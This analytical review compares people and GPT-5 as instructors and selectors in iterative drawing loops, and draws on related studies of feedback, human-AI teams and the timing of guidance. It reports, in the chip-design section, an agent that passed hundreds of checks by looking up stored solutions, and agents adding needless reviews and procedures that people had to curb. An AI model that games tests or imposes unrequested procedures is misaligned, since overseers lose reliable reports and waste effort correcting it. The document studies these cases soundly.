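In one setup, 46 people wrote the instructions for 20 chains, and GPT-5 chose which drawing to keep. In another, GPT-5 wrote the instructions for ten chains, and 32 people chose. The remaining two setups had no selector, so each new drawing went straight into the next round, even if it was worse. People wrote the instructions for 20 of these chains, and GPT-5 wrote them for ten.

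The table shows the average human rating in rounds 13 to 15 for every combination.

| Instructor | Human selector | GPT-5 as selector | No selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.70 | 2.88 | 2.26 |
| GPT-5 | 2.27 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

(The 2.70 and the 1.68 for GPT-5 in both roles are the derived values from before.)

Chains with human instructions finished higher than chains with GPT-5 instructions, by .43 points with human selectors, .58 with no selector and 1.20 with GPT-5 as selector. This supports the first view more directly than any measure of wording, because each comparison keeps the kind of selector the same. It doesn't show that GPT-5 would write worse instructions than people from the same information, since GPT-5 read the drawing's code while people looked at the picture.

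Selection also mattered. The chains that GPT-5 instructed finished .59 higher when people did the selecting instead of GPT-5. But their final score of 2.27 is only slightly above 2.13, roughly where the main AI-led chains began. If these ten chains started at about the same level, human selection prevented the decline, but GPT-5's instructions still produced little improvement.

People's instructions also did little to improve the drawings without a selector. Those chains finished at 2.26, while the main human-led chains started at about 2.19. The drawings seem to have improved clearly only when people wrote the instructions and either a person or GPT-5 could reject bad revisions.

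GPT-5's results as a selector are puzzling. It added .62 points to the chains that people instructed but almost nothing to the ones it instructed itself. Hu and colleagues report the second difference as .05, which doesn't quite match the averages in the table but is negligible either way. With human instructors, GPT-5 finished .18 points ahead of the human selectors. The one-sided p-value for that lead is .081, so it is weak evidence that GPT-5 selects better than people, but GPT-5 evidently selected well enough.

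### What the selectors accepted

Hu and colleagues also report how often the selector accepted the new drawing instead of going back to the old one.

| Instructor | Selector | New drawings accepted | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 66% | 62% to 70% |
| People | GPT-5 | 38% | 33% to 42% |
| GPT-5 | People | 34% | 30% to 39% |

People kept about two thirds of the revisions that other people had asked for, but only one third of those that GPT-5 had asked for. In the human-led chains, the selector usually judged the result of somebody else's instruction, so pride in their own idea can't explain much of the difference.

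These rates allow a rough estimate of how often each instructor's revisions helped. In the earlier notation, where p is the share of helpful revisions and a is the selector's accuracy, the acceptance rate is

ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)

The first part is the helpful revisions that the selector keeps, and the second is the harmful ones it keeps by mistake. If people always judged correctly (a = 1), 66% of the revisions from human instructions would be helpful, and 34% of those from GPT-5's. If they were right 80% of the time, the shares would be about 77% and 23%. As long as people judge equally well in both kinds of chain, and better than chance, the true difference in the share of helpful revisions is at least as large as the difference in acceptance rates.

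But if two thirds of people's revisions helped, their chains should have improved even without a selector, and they apparently improved very little. One explanation is that a bad revision does more harm than a good one does good. With p = .66, the two cancel out if a bad revision does about twice as much harm as a good one does good (.66/.34 is about 1.9). That is plausible for a drawing, because shortening an ear improves a cat only a little, while putting a patch of fur over its face can ruin it.

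This would also help explain how GPT-5 could match the human selectors while accepting far fewer revisions. When bad revisions do a lot of harm, a selector can reject some good ones and still do well if it also rejects most of the bad ones. GPT-5 must also have chosen better than chance. If the gains and losses from people's revisions roughly cancel out, accepting 38% of them at random would have left the drawings about where they started, well below 2.88.

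In the two mixed conditions, the kept drawings were probably better than the ratings suggest, because the ratings include rejected drawings and the selector rejected nearly two thirds. The drawings that people kept from GPT-5's instructions were therefore probably better than the average of 2.27.

Hu and colleagues don't report how often GPT-5 accepted revisions when it was also the instructor, although anyone could calculate this from their public data. If GPT-5 accepted nearly everything, it was barely selecting, which would help explain why its chains finished level with chains that had no selector.

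The result is more troubling if the selector rejected a fair number of revisions, because it must have discarded as much improvement as damage for the process to finish where it would have without selection. Suppose that 40 of 100 revisions help, 60 harm, and each has an effect of the same size. A selector that rejects 30 of each gains nothing overall. It keeps half of the harmful revisions and only a quarter of the helpful ones, which is worse than choosing at random.

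### Why the same selector helps in only one case

Human selectors found better drawings in the chains that GPT-5 instructed and finished .59 points higher, so good candidates were available. GPT-5 could also select well, at least between drawings that came from human instructions. Neither a lack of good candidates nor a general inability to select can therefore explain why GPT-5's selecting added nothing to its own chains.

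GPT-5 may miss the same faults when it selects as when it instructs, which would explain the result. Suppose GPT-5 writes an instruction to add amber eyes with vertical pupils, and the generator adds them but places the eyes too far apart. As selector, GPT-5 reads the new code and accepts the drawing because the code includes both details. A person looking at the picture sees a cat with a distorted face. When a person has instead asked for a smaller head, the revision is less likely to contain the kind of detail that GPT-5 overvalues, so GPT-5 is more likely to judge it correctly.

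Hu and colleagues did not test this inference. It fits GPT-5's failure, as an outside judge, to identify the human-led drawings as better, but several other explanations also fit the table.

The first rival explanation is that long descriptions make the selector's choice harder, even without a shared blind spot. After a short correction, the selector may have only one difference to judge, while a long description may lead to many changes at once, some better and some worse, to weigh against each other. People may be better at these hard comparisons, particularly because they could see the pictures and GPT-5 had only the code.

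The difference could also be partly chance, because GPT-5's instructions had only ten chains without a selector and ten with human selectors. The puzzling result is an effect of .62 in one row and about zero in the other. The published effect sizes imply a spread of about .77 points between drawings. This gives a standard error of roughly .21 if the three late drawings from each chain are independent, and roughly .37 if they are so alike that they count as one. The .62 effect is therefore between 1.7 and 2.9 standard errors from zero, and the usual threshold for statistical significance is about 2.

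The six conditions were also separate experiments with different participants, and Hu and colleagues do not report assigning people to them at random. The people who wrote instructions with GPT-5 as selector may have been slightly better at it than those who wrote without a selector, which would make GPT-5 look like a better selector than it was.

Finally, scores near 1.7 are so close to the bottom of the scale that a small benefit from GPT-5's selecting might not show.

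Researchers could settle much of this without running new chains by having GPT-5 choose between pairs of old and new drawings from the existing experiments, then comparing its choices with new human judgements of the same pairs. If GPT-5 agreed with people about equally often for both instructors, the shared blind spot would be an unlikely explanation. If it agreed much less often on pairs from its own instructions, the next step would be to show it the pictures and to try Claude on the same pairs. Better results with the pictures would suggest that the code was the problem, and better results from Claude would suggest that the problem was specific to GPT-5.

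### Whether the generator is to blame

GPT-5 was the generator in both main conditions, with the same prompt, so its weaknesses alone can't explain why one kind of chain improved and the other declined. But if GPT-5 carries out short corrections better than full descriptions, both the instructions and their execution would contribute to the gap.

Identifying which role failed would require checking whether each new drawing followed its instruction, as well as whether it came closer to the reference. If GPT-5's instruction is to make the whiskers finer, and the generator does so but the cat still looks wrong, the fault is in the instruction. Hu and colleagues had people rate only the similarity to the reference.

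Poor execution could also limit both kinds of chain. Even the human-led drawings ended with low ratings, perhaps partly because the generator couldn't carry out good instructions. Two studies outside drawing measure how often models fail to carry out guidance that is correct or very nearly correct.

### Feedback from someone who knows the answer

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, used questions with known answers. One model, the solver, tried a question. If its answer was wrong, a second model (GPT-4.1 mini) received the correct answer, along with the full solution where there was one, and wrote feedback on the mistake. A filter removed the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. The solver then tried again, up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in its prompt.

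The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning. The nine tasks included competition mathematics, science questions, general knowledge and long multiplication. For each task, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues estimated a target, the score a solver would reach if it made full use of the feedback.

Scores rose quickly over the first two to four attempts and then levelled off below the target. Even the best solvers finished 15 to 25 points short on AIME 2024 and 3 to 8 points short on the science questions in GPQA. Both versions of Claude learned to multiply five-digit numbers almost perfectly. But when models had to apply unfamiliar rules based on hexadecimal arithmetic, none got above 20%, although the feedback on that task was also less reliable.

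Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME 2024 with detailed feedback, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. The content of an instruction therefore matters even when the check is perfect, as it did in the molecule experiments with Feedback Descent.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to classify by cause the errors that the two Claude versions still made on four tasks. It attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them to the solver's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. Some of the 100% figures come from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so they rest on few cases. On MMLU Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, o4-mini attributed roughly three in ten remaining errors to the feedback itself, so the guidance is better described as near-perfect than perfect.

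On a multiple-choice question, a solver told its answer is wrong can simply try the other options one by one, but the models often went back to the same one or two. Having a solver write 25 answers and discard any it had already tried raised the scores, but still not to the target. The repetition resembles contextual drag, since the old attempts stayed in the prompt, but the study doesn't establish the cause. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found no clear link with the model's confidence, the popularity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps.

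### Feedback from a program

A model wrote the feedback in that study, so some of it could be wrong or unclear. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed this uncertainty by using requirements that a program can check completely. For example, a text may have to be exactly 120 words long and contain four given words. If a draft has 131 words and lacks one of the four, the program reports that the draft is 11 words too long and names the missing word. The model could revise up to eight times, and after every failed attempt the program listed everything that was still wrong.

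The experiment tested 19 models on 480 cases of each of three kinds. One kind required an exact length and certain words, as in the example. The lexical cases required particular words, often in a given position or at the end of a given sentence. The compositional cases set the number of sentences and either banned some words or limited the length of each sentence. A case counted as a success only if one draft met all its requirements. The table shows some of the results.

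| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, after 8 revisions | Average of all three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% | 96.2% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 79.4% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 43.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3% | 15.6% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 1.5% | 17.4% |

Hardly any model could hit an exact length on the first try, but the best ones almost always hit it after exact feedback. Others received the same kind of feedback eight times and still failed in most cases. Model size doesn't explain the difference well, because Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, beat much larger ones.

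To test whether some models did badly because they started from worse drafts, Jiang, Liu and colleagues gave different models the same first drafts in 240 of the exact-length cases. With drafts written by Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 84.6% of cases and Qwen3 14B itself in 15.8%. Llama led by 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points across six such comparisons. The draft, the goal and the rules for feedback were all held fixed, so a difference this large has to come from how the models revise.

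In tests of single revisions, a program asked for many different changes to the same text. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged, whether the program asked it to delete ten words or add twenty. Qwen3 32B tended to delete too much and add too little. A generator with similar habits could respond to a good instruction by leaving the cat's ears as they were or shrinking them to dots.

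In 79% to 90% of failed runs, depending on the kind of requirement, the model repeated an earlier draft character for character. Most often, it returned the same text three times in a row at the end of the run. The feedback was still correct but no longer had any effect.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested whether a long record of failed attempts traps the models, as the third view might suggest, and found that most of the failures remained without it. They took exact-length runs in which a model had begun to repeat itself and deleted the earlier drafts and feedback, but kept the current draft and the latest report. The next draft was then more likely to be new, by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. Final success rose less, by 10.8 points to 21.7% for Llama and by 5.0 points to 8.3% for GLM. On other tasks and with other models, deleting the record sometimes made repetition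 more likely.

Neither study can show a decline, because a question or text left the loop as soon as it was right, so the models could only improve or get stuck. The studies show that poor execution can produce a plateau despite good guidance, but they provide little evidence about how good work becomes worse.

They also don't show how well GPT-5, the generator in the cat experiments, executes instructions, since neither tested it. The near-perfect scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 suggest that the problem is fading in the best models, at least for requirements that a program can count. Drawing is harder because, to make the ears smaller, the generator has to find them among the shapes in the code and judge how much smaller they should be, without being told exactly how far off it is.

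### An experiment that would separate the roles

A decisive experiment would vary the instructor, the selector and the generator independently, run every combination over the same period, and assign participants to combinations at random. It would show people and models the same rendered pictures and clearly prompt the models for a correction. All combinations would start from the same set of drawings, as the models in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* started from the same drafts.

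It would need more chains than Hu and colleagues used. With a spread of .77 points, and on the cautious assumption that the late drawings in a chain count as one, detecting an effect as large as the puzzling .62 would take roughly 50 chains for each combination of instructor and selector. (This gives an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual threshold.)

It would also help to include a perfect version of each role, which is possible with simpler targets, such as a face made of ten coloured shapes whose positions are known. A program could compare the drawing with the target and write an exactly correct instruction, such as "move the left eye 20 units to the right". It could always keep the version with the smaller error, and it could carry out such instructions without a mistake.

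Researchers could start with a loop in which GPT-5 fills all three roles, then substitute the program for GPT-5 in one role at a time. If the drawings improved steadily when the program wrote the instructions, but only stopped getting worse when it did the selecting, instructing would be the main weakness. Researchers could also have the program fill two roles at once, because the results with GPT-5 as selector suggest that the value of one role depends on who fills another. If the drawings stayed poor even with the program as both instructor and selector, the generator would be the main obstacle.

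A smaller version would need only one round. People and GPT-5 would each write an instruction for the same drawing, the generator would carry out each instruction several times, and new evaluators would judge whether each result was closer to the reference than the starting drawing. This would measure how often each instructor's revisions help without relying on the selector's judgement, as the acceptance rates do. It would also show how much a bad revision worsens the drawing compared with how much a good one improves it.

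## How much human guidance prevents the decline, and at which step

People's time is the most expensive part of a human-led loop, so it would help to know how many rounds a model could take over. Hu and colleagues ran chains in which people and GPT-5 took turns at random, with people leading about 75%, 50% or 25% of the rounds. Whoever led a round first chose between the last two drawings and then wrote the next instruction. They ran 20 chains for each share, and each person led only one round.

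| Rounds led by people | Average rating, rounds 13–15 | Lead over AI-led chains | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.70 | 1.01 (p < .001) | +.25 |
| 75% | 2.23 | .55 (p < .001) | −.07 |
| 50% | 2.02 | .34 (p = .003) | −.12 |
| 25% | 1.85 | .17 (p = .056) | −.23 |
| None | 1.68 | – | −.23 |

The final drawings were better when people led more of the rounds, but none of the mixed chains improved over time. Hu and colleagues give no ranges for the three mixed-chain correlations. If each is based on about 300 drawings, one for every round of the 20 chains, the −.07 correlation with people leading 75% of the rounds is consistent with a plateau, and the −.23 with people leading 25% is a decline. The −.12 with people leading half is borderline, with a range of about −.23 to −.01, and probably wider because drawings in the same chain depend on each other. People therefore seem to have prevented a clear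 decline when they led 75% of the rounds, and perhaps when they led half. It's uncertain whether leading a quarter helped at all, because a two-sided test would give that .17-point lead a p-value of about .11.

The averages give no sign that the first few human rounds bring most of the benefit. Each of the first three increases in the human share added about .2 points, and the last, from 75% to 100%, added .47, though the uncertainty is large enough that the true gains could be equal. Hu and colleagues also report a correlation of −.97 between GPT-5's share of the rounds and the final rating. The five averages in the table reproduce that figure, so it rests on only five data points.

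GPT-5's rounds apparently made the results worse. Ratings in the fully human-led chains rose from about 2.19 to 2.70, so if the rise was steady, they had reached about 2.4 after seven or eight rounds. The 50% chains had that many human-led rounds, plus seven or eight led by GPT-5, and finished at 2.02. The same estimate gives about 2.6 for the human rounds in the 75% chains and 2.3 for those in the 25% chains, and both sets of chains finished lower than that. People with time for only a few rounds would probably have gotten better results by leading those and then stopping.

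### Taking turns or dividing the roles

A chain of 15 rounds involves 28 decisions: 15 instructions and 13 choices between drawings. In the 50% chains, people made about half of these decisions, and the chains finished at 2.02. People also made about half when they wrote every instruction and GPT-5 did all the selecting, but those chains finished at 2.88. When GPT-5 wrote the instructions and people did the selecting, the chains finished at 2.27, although the difference from the 50% chains could be due to chance.

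One reason for the difference is that when people and GPT-5 take turns, GPT-5 sometimes judges the result of its own instruction, which never happens when people hold one role throughout. When GPT-5 judged the results of its own instructions, its selections added almost nothing. If people lead a share q of the rounds, chosen at random, GPT-5 both writes an instruction and judges its result in (1 − q)² of cases, which is 6% when people lead 75% of the rounds, 25% when they lead half, and 56% when they lead a quarter.

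This can't be the whole explanation. Suppose every round contributed as much as it would in a chain that kept the same instructor and selector throughout. In the 50% chains, the four combinations of instructor and selector are equally common, so the expected final rating is the average of their results:

(2.70 + 2.88 + 2.27 + 1.68)/4 = 2.38

The actual rating was .36 lower. The 75% chains also fell .36 short of their expected rating (2.59), and the 25% chains fell .23 short of theirs (2.08). The two .36 shortfalls are roughly two to three standard errors, depending on how independent the late drawings in a chain are. Taking turns therefore seems to have produced lower ratings than expected from the separate contributions.

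The shortfall could mean that GPT-5 did damage that later human input could not fully correct, as Hu and colleagues claim, or that GPT-5 kept undoing people's repairs. Suppose a person fully corrects the cat's overly tall ears in round six. In round seven, GPT-5 describes the whole cat again, including its upright triangular ears, and the generator makes them too tall again.

The existing data could help separate these explanations. People should have led all of the last five rounds in about five of the twenty 75% chains by chance. If the drawings in those chains improved at the usual human-led pace once GPT-5 had stopped, its earlier damage was repairable. Five chains are few, so it would also help to compare how much human rounds improved the drawing after a round led by GPT-5 and after one led by another person.

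### What a person contributes

"Human guidance" can mean at least four things. A person may supply the goal, a diagnosis of what is wrong, a judgement of which version is better, or ideas that the model would not have tried.

In the cat experiments, GPT-5 received the reference picture in every round, so it already had the goal. People who worked alone also improved their drawings, so variety among contributors wasn't necessary. The experiments with fixed roles come closest to separating the other two human contributions, judgement and diagnosis. Human judgement alone stopped the decline, but the drawings clearly improved only with human diagnosis, whether a human or an AI did the selecting.

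In other work, keeping the agents on the original goal can be most of a person's job. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes eight projects in which agents looked for better algorithms for chip-design software. The researchers set a demanding target and left the method open. In one project, they rejected results that made a theorem easy to prove by changing the problem. This kept the agents on the original question without giving them any of the answer.

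In these projects, passing automatic tests did not always mean that an agent had met its goal. One agent was supposed to build a general optimiser for circuits. Its program passed hundreds of checks by looking up stored solutions, and the researchers discovered this only when they tried circuits that were not in the store. One of the researchers' own technical suggestions made a tool faster, but another did not improve the results. Zhu and colleagues did not run the same projects without human intervention, so we don't know how much the intervention helped.

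A very general remark from a human can add variety. *Pando* (2026), a study of methods for explaining what models do, includes a record of the 22 human inputs that a research agent received over 25.5 hours. It reports that none of them directed the agent to any of its nine breakthroughs. But after almost four hours of small adjustments, the researchers told the agent to try radical approaches, and this got it out of a plateau, using an idea of its own. When they encouraged it to try a method that it had given low priority, the method didn't help.

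Suggestions can also narrow the search. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), people asked the agent for bolder hypotheses and listed five example directions. The agent then tried versions of all five. The study had no comparison run without the list, so the suggestions may have replaced better ideas or worse ones.

### Stories with no target

*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled test of mixing people and models. Two of the researchers also worked on the cat experiments. Each network had 25 positions and ran for 25 rounds. In every round, the person or model in each position chose a story from a neighbouring position and elaborated on it. All the networks started from the same short story about a man called John, whose cat was playing with his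 lost key.

People wrote the stories in one network, GPT-4o wrote them in another, and both wrote stories in a third. About a hundred other people rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 5.

| Network | Average creativity | Change from first to last rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 3.57 | +0.46 |
| People only | 2.48 | −0.13 |
| Mixed | 2.33 | +0.26 |

The story result is the opposite of the cat result. The stories improved when models did everything but not when people did everything, so human involvement is not always what keeps a loop from stalling.

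The mixed network also did worse than expected from how people and GPT-4o performed separately. Shiiku and colleagues describe an equal split, but their totals imply that people wrote 254 of its 625 stories, or 41%. If people and GPT-4o had each written as well as they did on their own, the average would have been about 3.1. The mixed network ended with the most varied stories, measured by differences in wording. People, or at least the combination of people and GPT-4o, had added variety, but the raters did not find the stories more creative overall.

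These results call for caution because each condition had only one network (25 positions over 25 rounds make exactly 625 stories). A single influential story could have affected many later ones. GPT-4o is also an old model.

The difference in tasks probably explains much of the contrast with the cat experiments. The GPT-4o stories dropped John and his key and moved towards dreams and the cosmos, while people kept the original characters. The instruction was to elaborate creatively, so moving away from the original carried no penalty, though it would have been drift if the goal had been to preserve the story. In the cat experiments, a drawing scored lower when it moved away from the reference picture.

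### When combining people and AI makes results worse

Research on other tasks also shows that adding a person can lower performance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever did better alone, with a Hedges' g (an effect size much like Cohen's d) of −0.23 (range −0.39 to −0.07). Combining them helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better.

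Those studies mostly used older kinds of AI. A follow-up in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers, almost none of them in the first analysis. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

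Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is consistent with fixed roles working better than taking turns. But Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because the studies also differed in other ways. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

Neither analysis measures whether work gets better or worse over rounds, but both show why a comparison with unaided people is not enough to justify human guidance. A study must also test the AI without the person, as Hu and colleagues did.

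### When and how often to step in

In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) varied the timing of guidance to a system that takes a research idea through 23 stages to a finished paper. They ran it on ten machine-learning topics with seven schedules of guidance.

| Points at which advice arrived | Papers finished | Average quality (1–10) | Papers scoring at least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
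| Three early points | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Three late points | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Three checkpoints, early and late | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| The end of each phase | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Six selected points | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| All 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Three of the six selected points were early (choosing the literature, forming hypotheses and designing experiments) and three were late (analysing results, drafting the paper and doing the final quality check). Early advice alone hardly raised the quality. Late advice could make the claims more accurate, but it couldn't supply evidence the experiments hadn't produced. Combining early and late advice worked much better than using either alone.

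One topic was a comparison of eight methods for testing statistical models. Without advice, all eight produced results of zero, and the system wrote a paper about them anyway. Its check for invented numbers found nothing wrong because the zeros were real measurements. In the six-point version, the advice included a request to verify that the methods gave different results, and that paper scored 8 instead of 4.

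The experiment has serious weaknesses. Liu and colleagues used scripted advice, not live people, and the averages cover only the finished papers. The schedule with advice at all 23 stages included the same six stages as the smaller schedule and added mostly simple approvals at the rest, and it is hard to see why approvals would lower the score by two points. Liu and colleagues suggest that the approvals add noise, but with so few papers the difference could also be due to chance. For the topic just described, the score comes from the system's own final check, which was also one of the stages that received advice. The paper gives two counts of the interventions in the six-stage schedule, 6 and 19, so it isn't clear how much human time the schedule would take.

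Software developers seem to do better when they step in often, though the evidence is observational. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use a coding agent on 33 problems in projects they knew. Developers who divided a problem into steps and reviewed each one succeeded more often than those who handed over the whole problem at once. They also needed more prompts, 11.0 per problem compared with 7.0. The developers chose their own approach, so those who took smaller steps may also have understood the code better.

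These developers gave much of their input after they had seen the agent's work. They included expert knowledge in 49% of requests for new code and 65% of requests to correct code that the agent had already changed. Like the expert in DAgger, they gave advice about the situation the agent had reached.

Many coding tasks apparently need little or no steering. In *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026) examined 7,581 sets of code changes proposed by GitHub's coding agent. Nobody intervened in 58% of them, and when developers did intervene, the median was two exchanges. This doesn't show whether more steering would have helped, because developers tend to step in when something has gone wrong. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) measures whether guidance reaches a coding agent before it starts changing files, but the experiment was too small to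 estimate the effect on success.

### The cost of human time

The cat experiments suggest a way to save some of this time. Letting GPT-5 do all the selecting spared people 13 of the 28 decisions in a chain, with no measurable loss of quality. Handing over a quarter of the rounds spared them only about seven decisions and lowered the score by .47 points. Hu and colleagues don't report how long each decision took, but writing an instruction probably takes longer than choosing a drawing, so letting GPT-5 select may save less time than the number of decisions suggests.

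For longer projects, *MatHarness* (2026), which describes a research agent for materials science, divides the number of human interventions into two parts:

H = H_cap + H_run

H_cap covers work that people do once, such as adding a capability to the system. H_run covers decisions they must make in every run, such as changing its direction or ending it. In the cat loop, writing a better prompt for the instructor would count as H_cap, and correcting the ears would count as H_run. The distinction matters because using the system more spreads the one-time work over more runs, but doesn't reduce the work needed in each run.

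Agents can also create work for the people supervising them. In one of the chip-design projects, four of the 16 interventions that Zhu and colleagues selected for analysis were meant to stop or limit unnecessary reviews and procedures. But too little guidance can waste computing. *SWE-chat* (2026) reports that vibe-coding sessions used about three times as many tokens per 100 lines of saved code as sessions in which people and agents collaborated more closely. The two kinds of session may have involved different tasks, and the number of lines is a poor measure of the code's quality.

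### Tasks with a test and tasks that people judge

Human suggestions often add little when a program can score the work. In the clearest case, Chen and colleagues' automated researchers did about equally well with and without starting ideas from human experts. People may still need to choose the test and notice when work scores high without achieving its purpose, as happened with the stored circuits.

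Without such a test, finishing the work is a poor sign of success. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents completed all five of their papers without any research advice, but that result doesn't measure the papers' quality. Experts graded two papers for Kirgis and colleagues, and both failed even though they were also complete.

But a task that people judge doesn't necessarily need people to guide it. Human raters scored both the cats and the stories, but only the cats got worse when models worked alone. This may depend on whether the model can predict what people will prefer. GPT-5 rated the human-led and AI-led cats about equally, while GPT-4o could evidently write stories that people found creative. It would therefore make sense to have people and the model compare the same pairs of results, and see how often they agree, before paying for guidance in every round.

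GPT-5 selected well among drawings made from human instructions but wrote poor instructions itself, so even good agreement would not show that the model can say what to change. The effect of timing in such tasks is also largely unknown. Nobody seems to have tested whether five human rounds help a drawing more at the beginning, at the end or spread through the chain, or whether people could achieve as much by writing better criteria once, before the loop starts.
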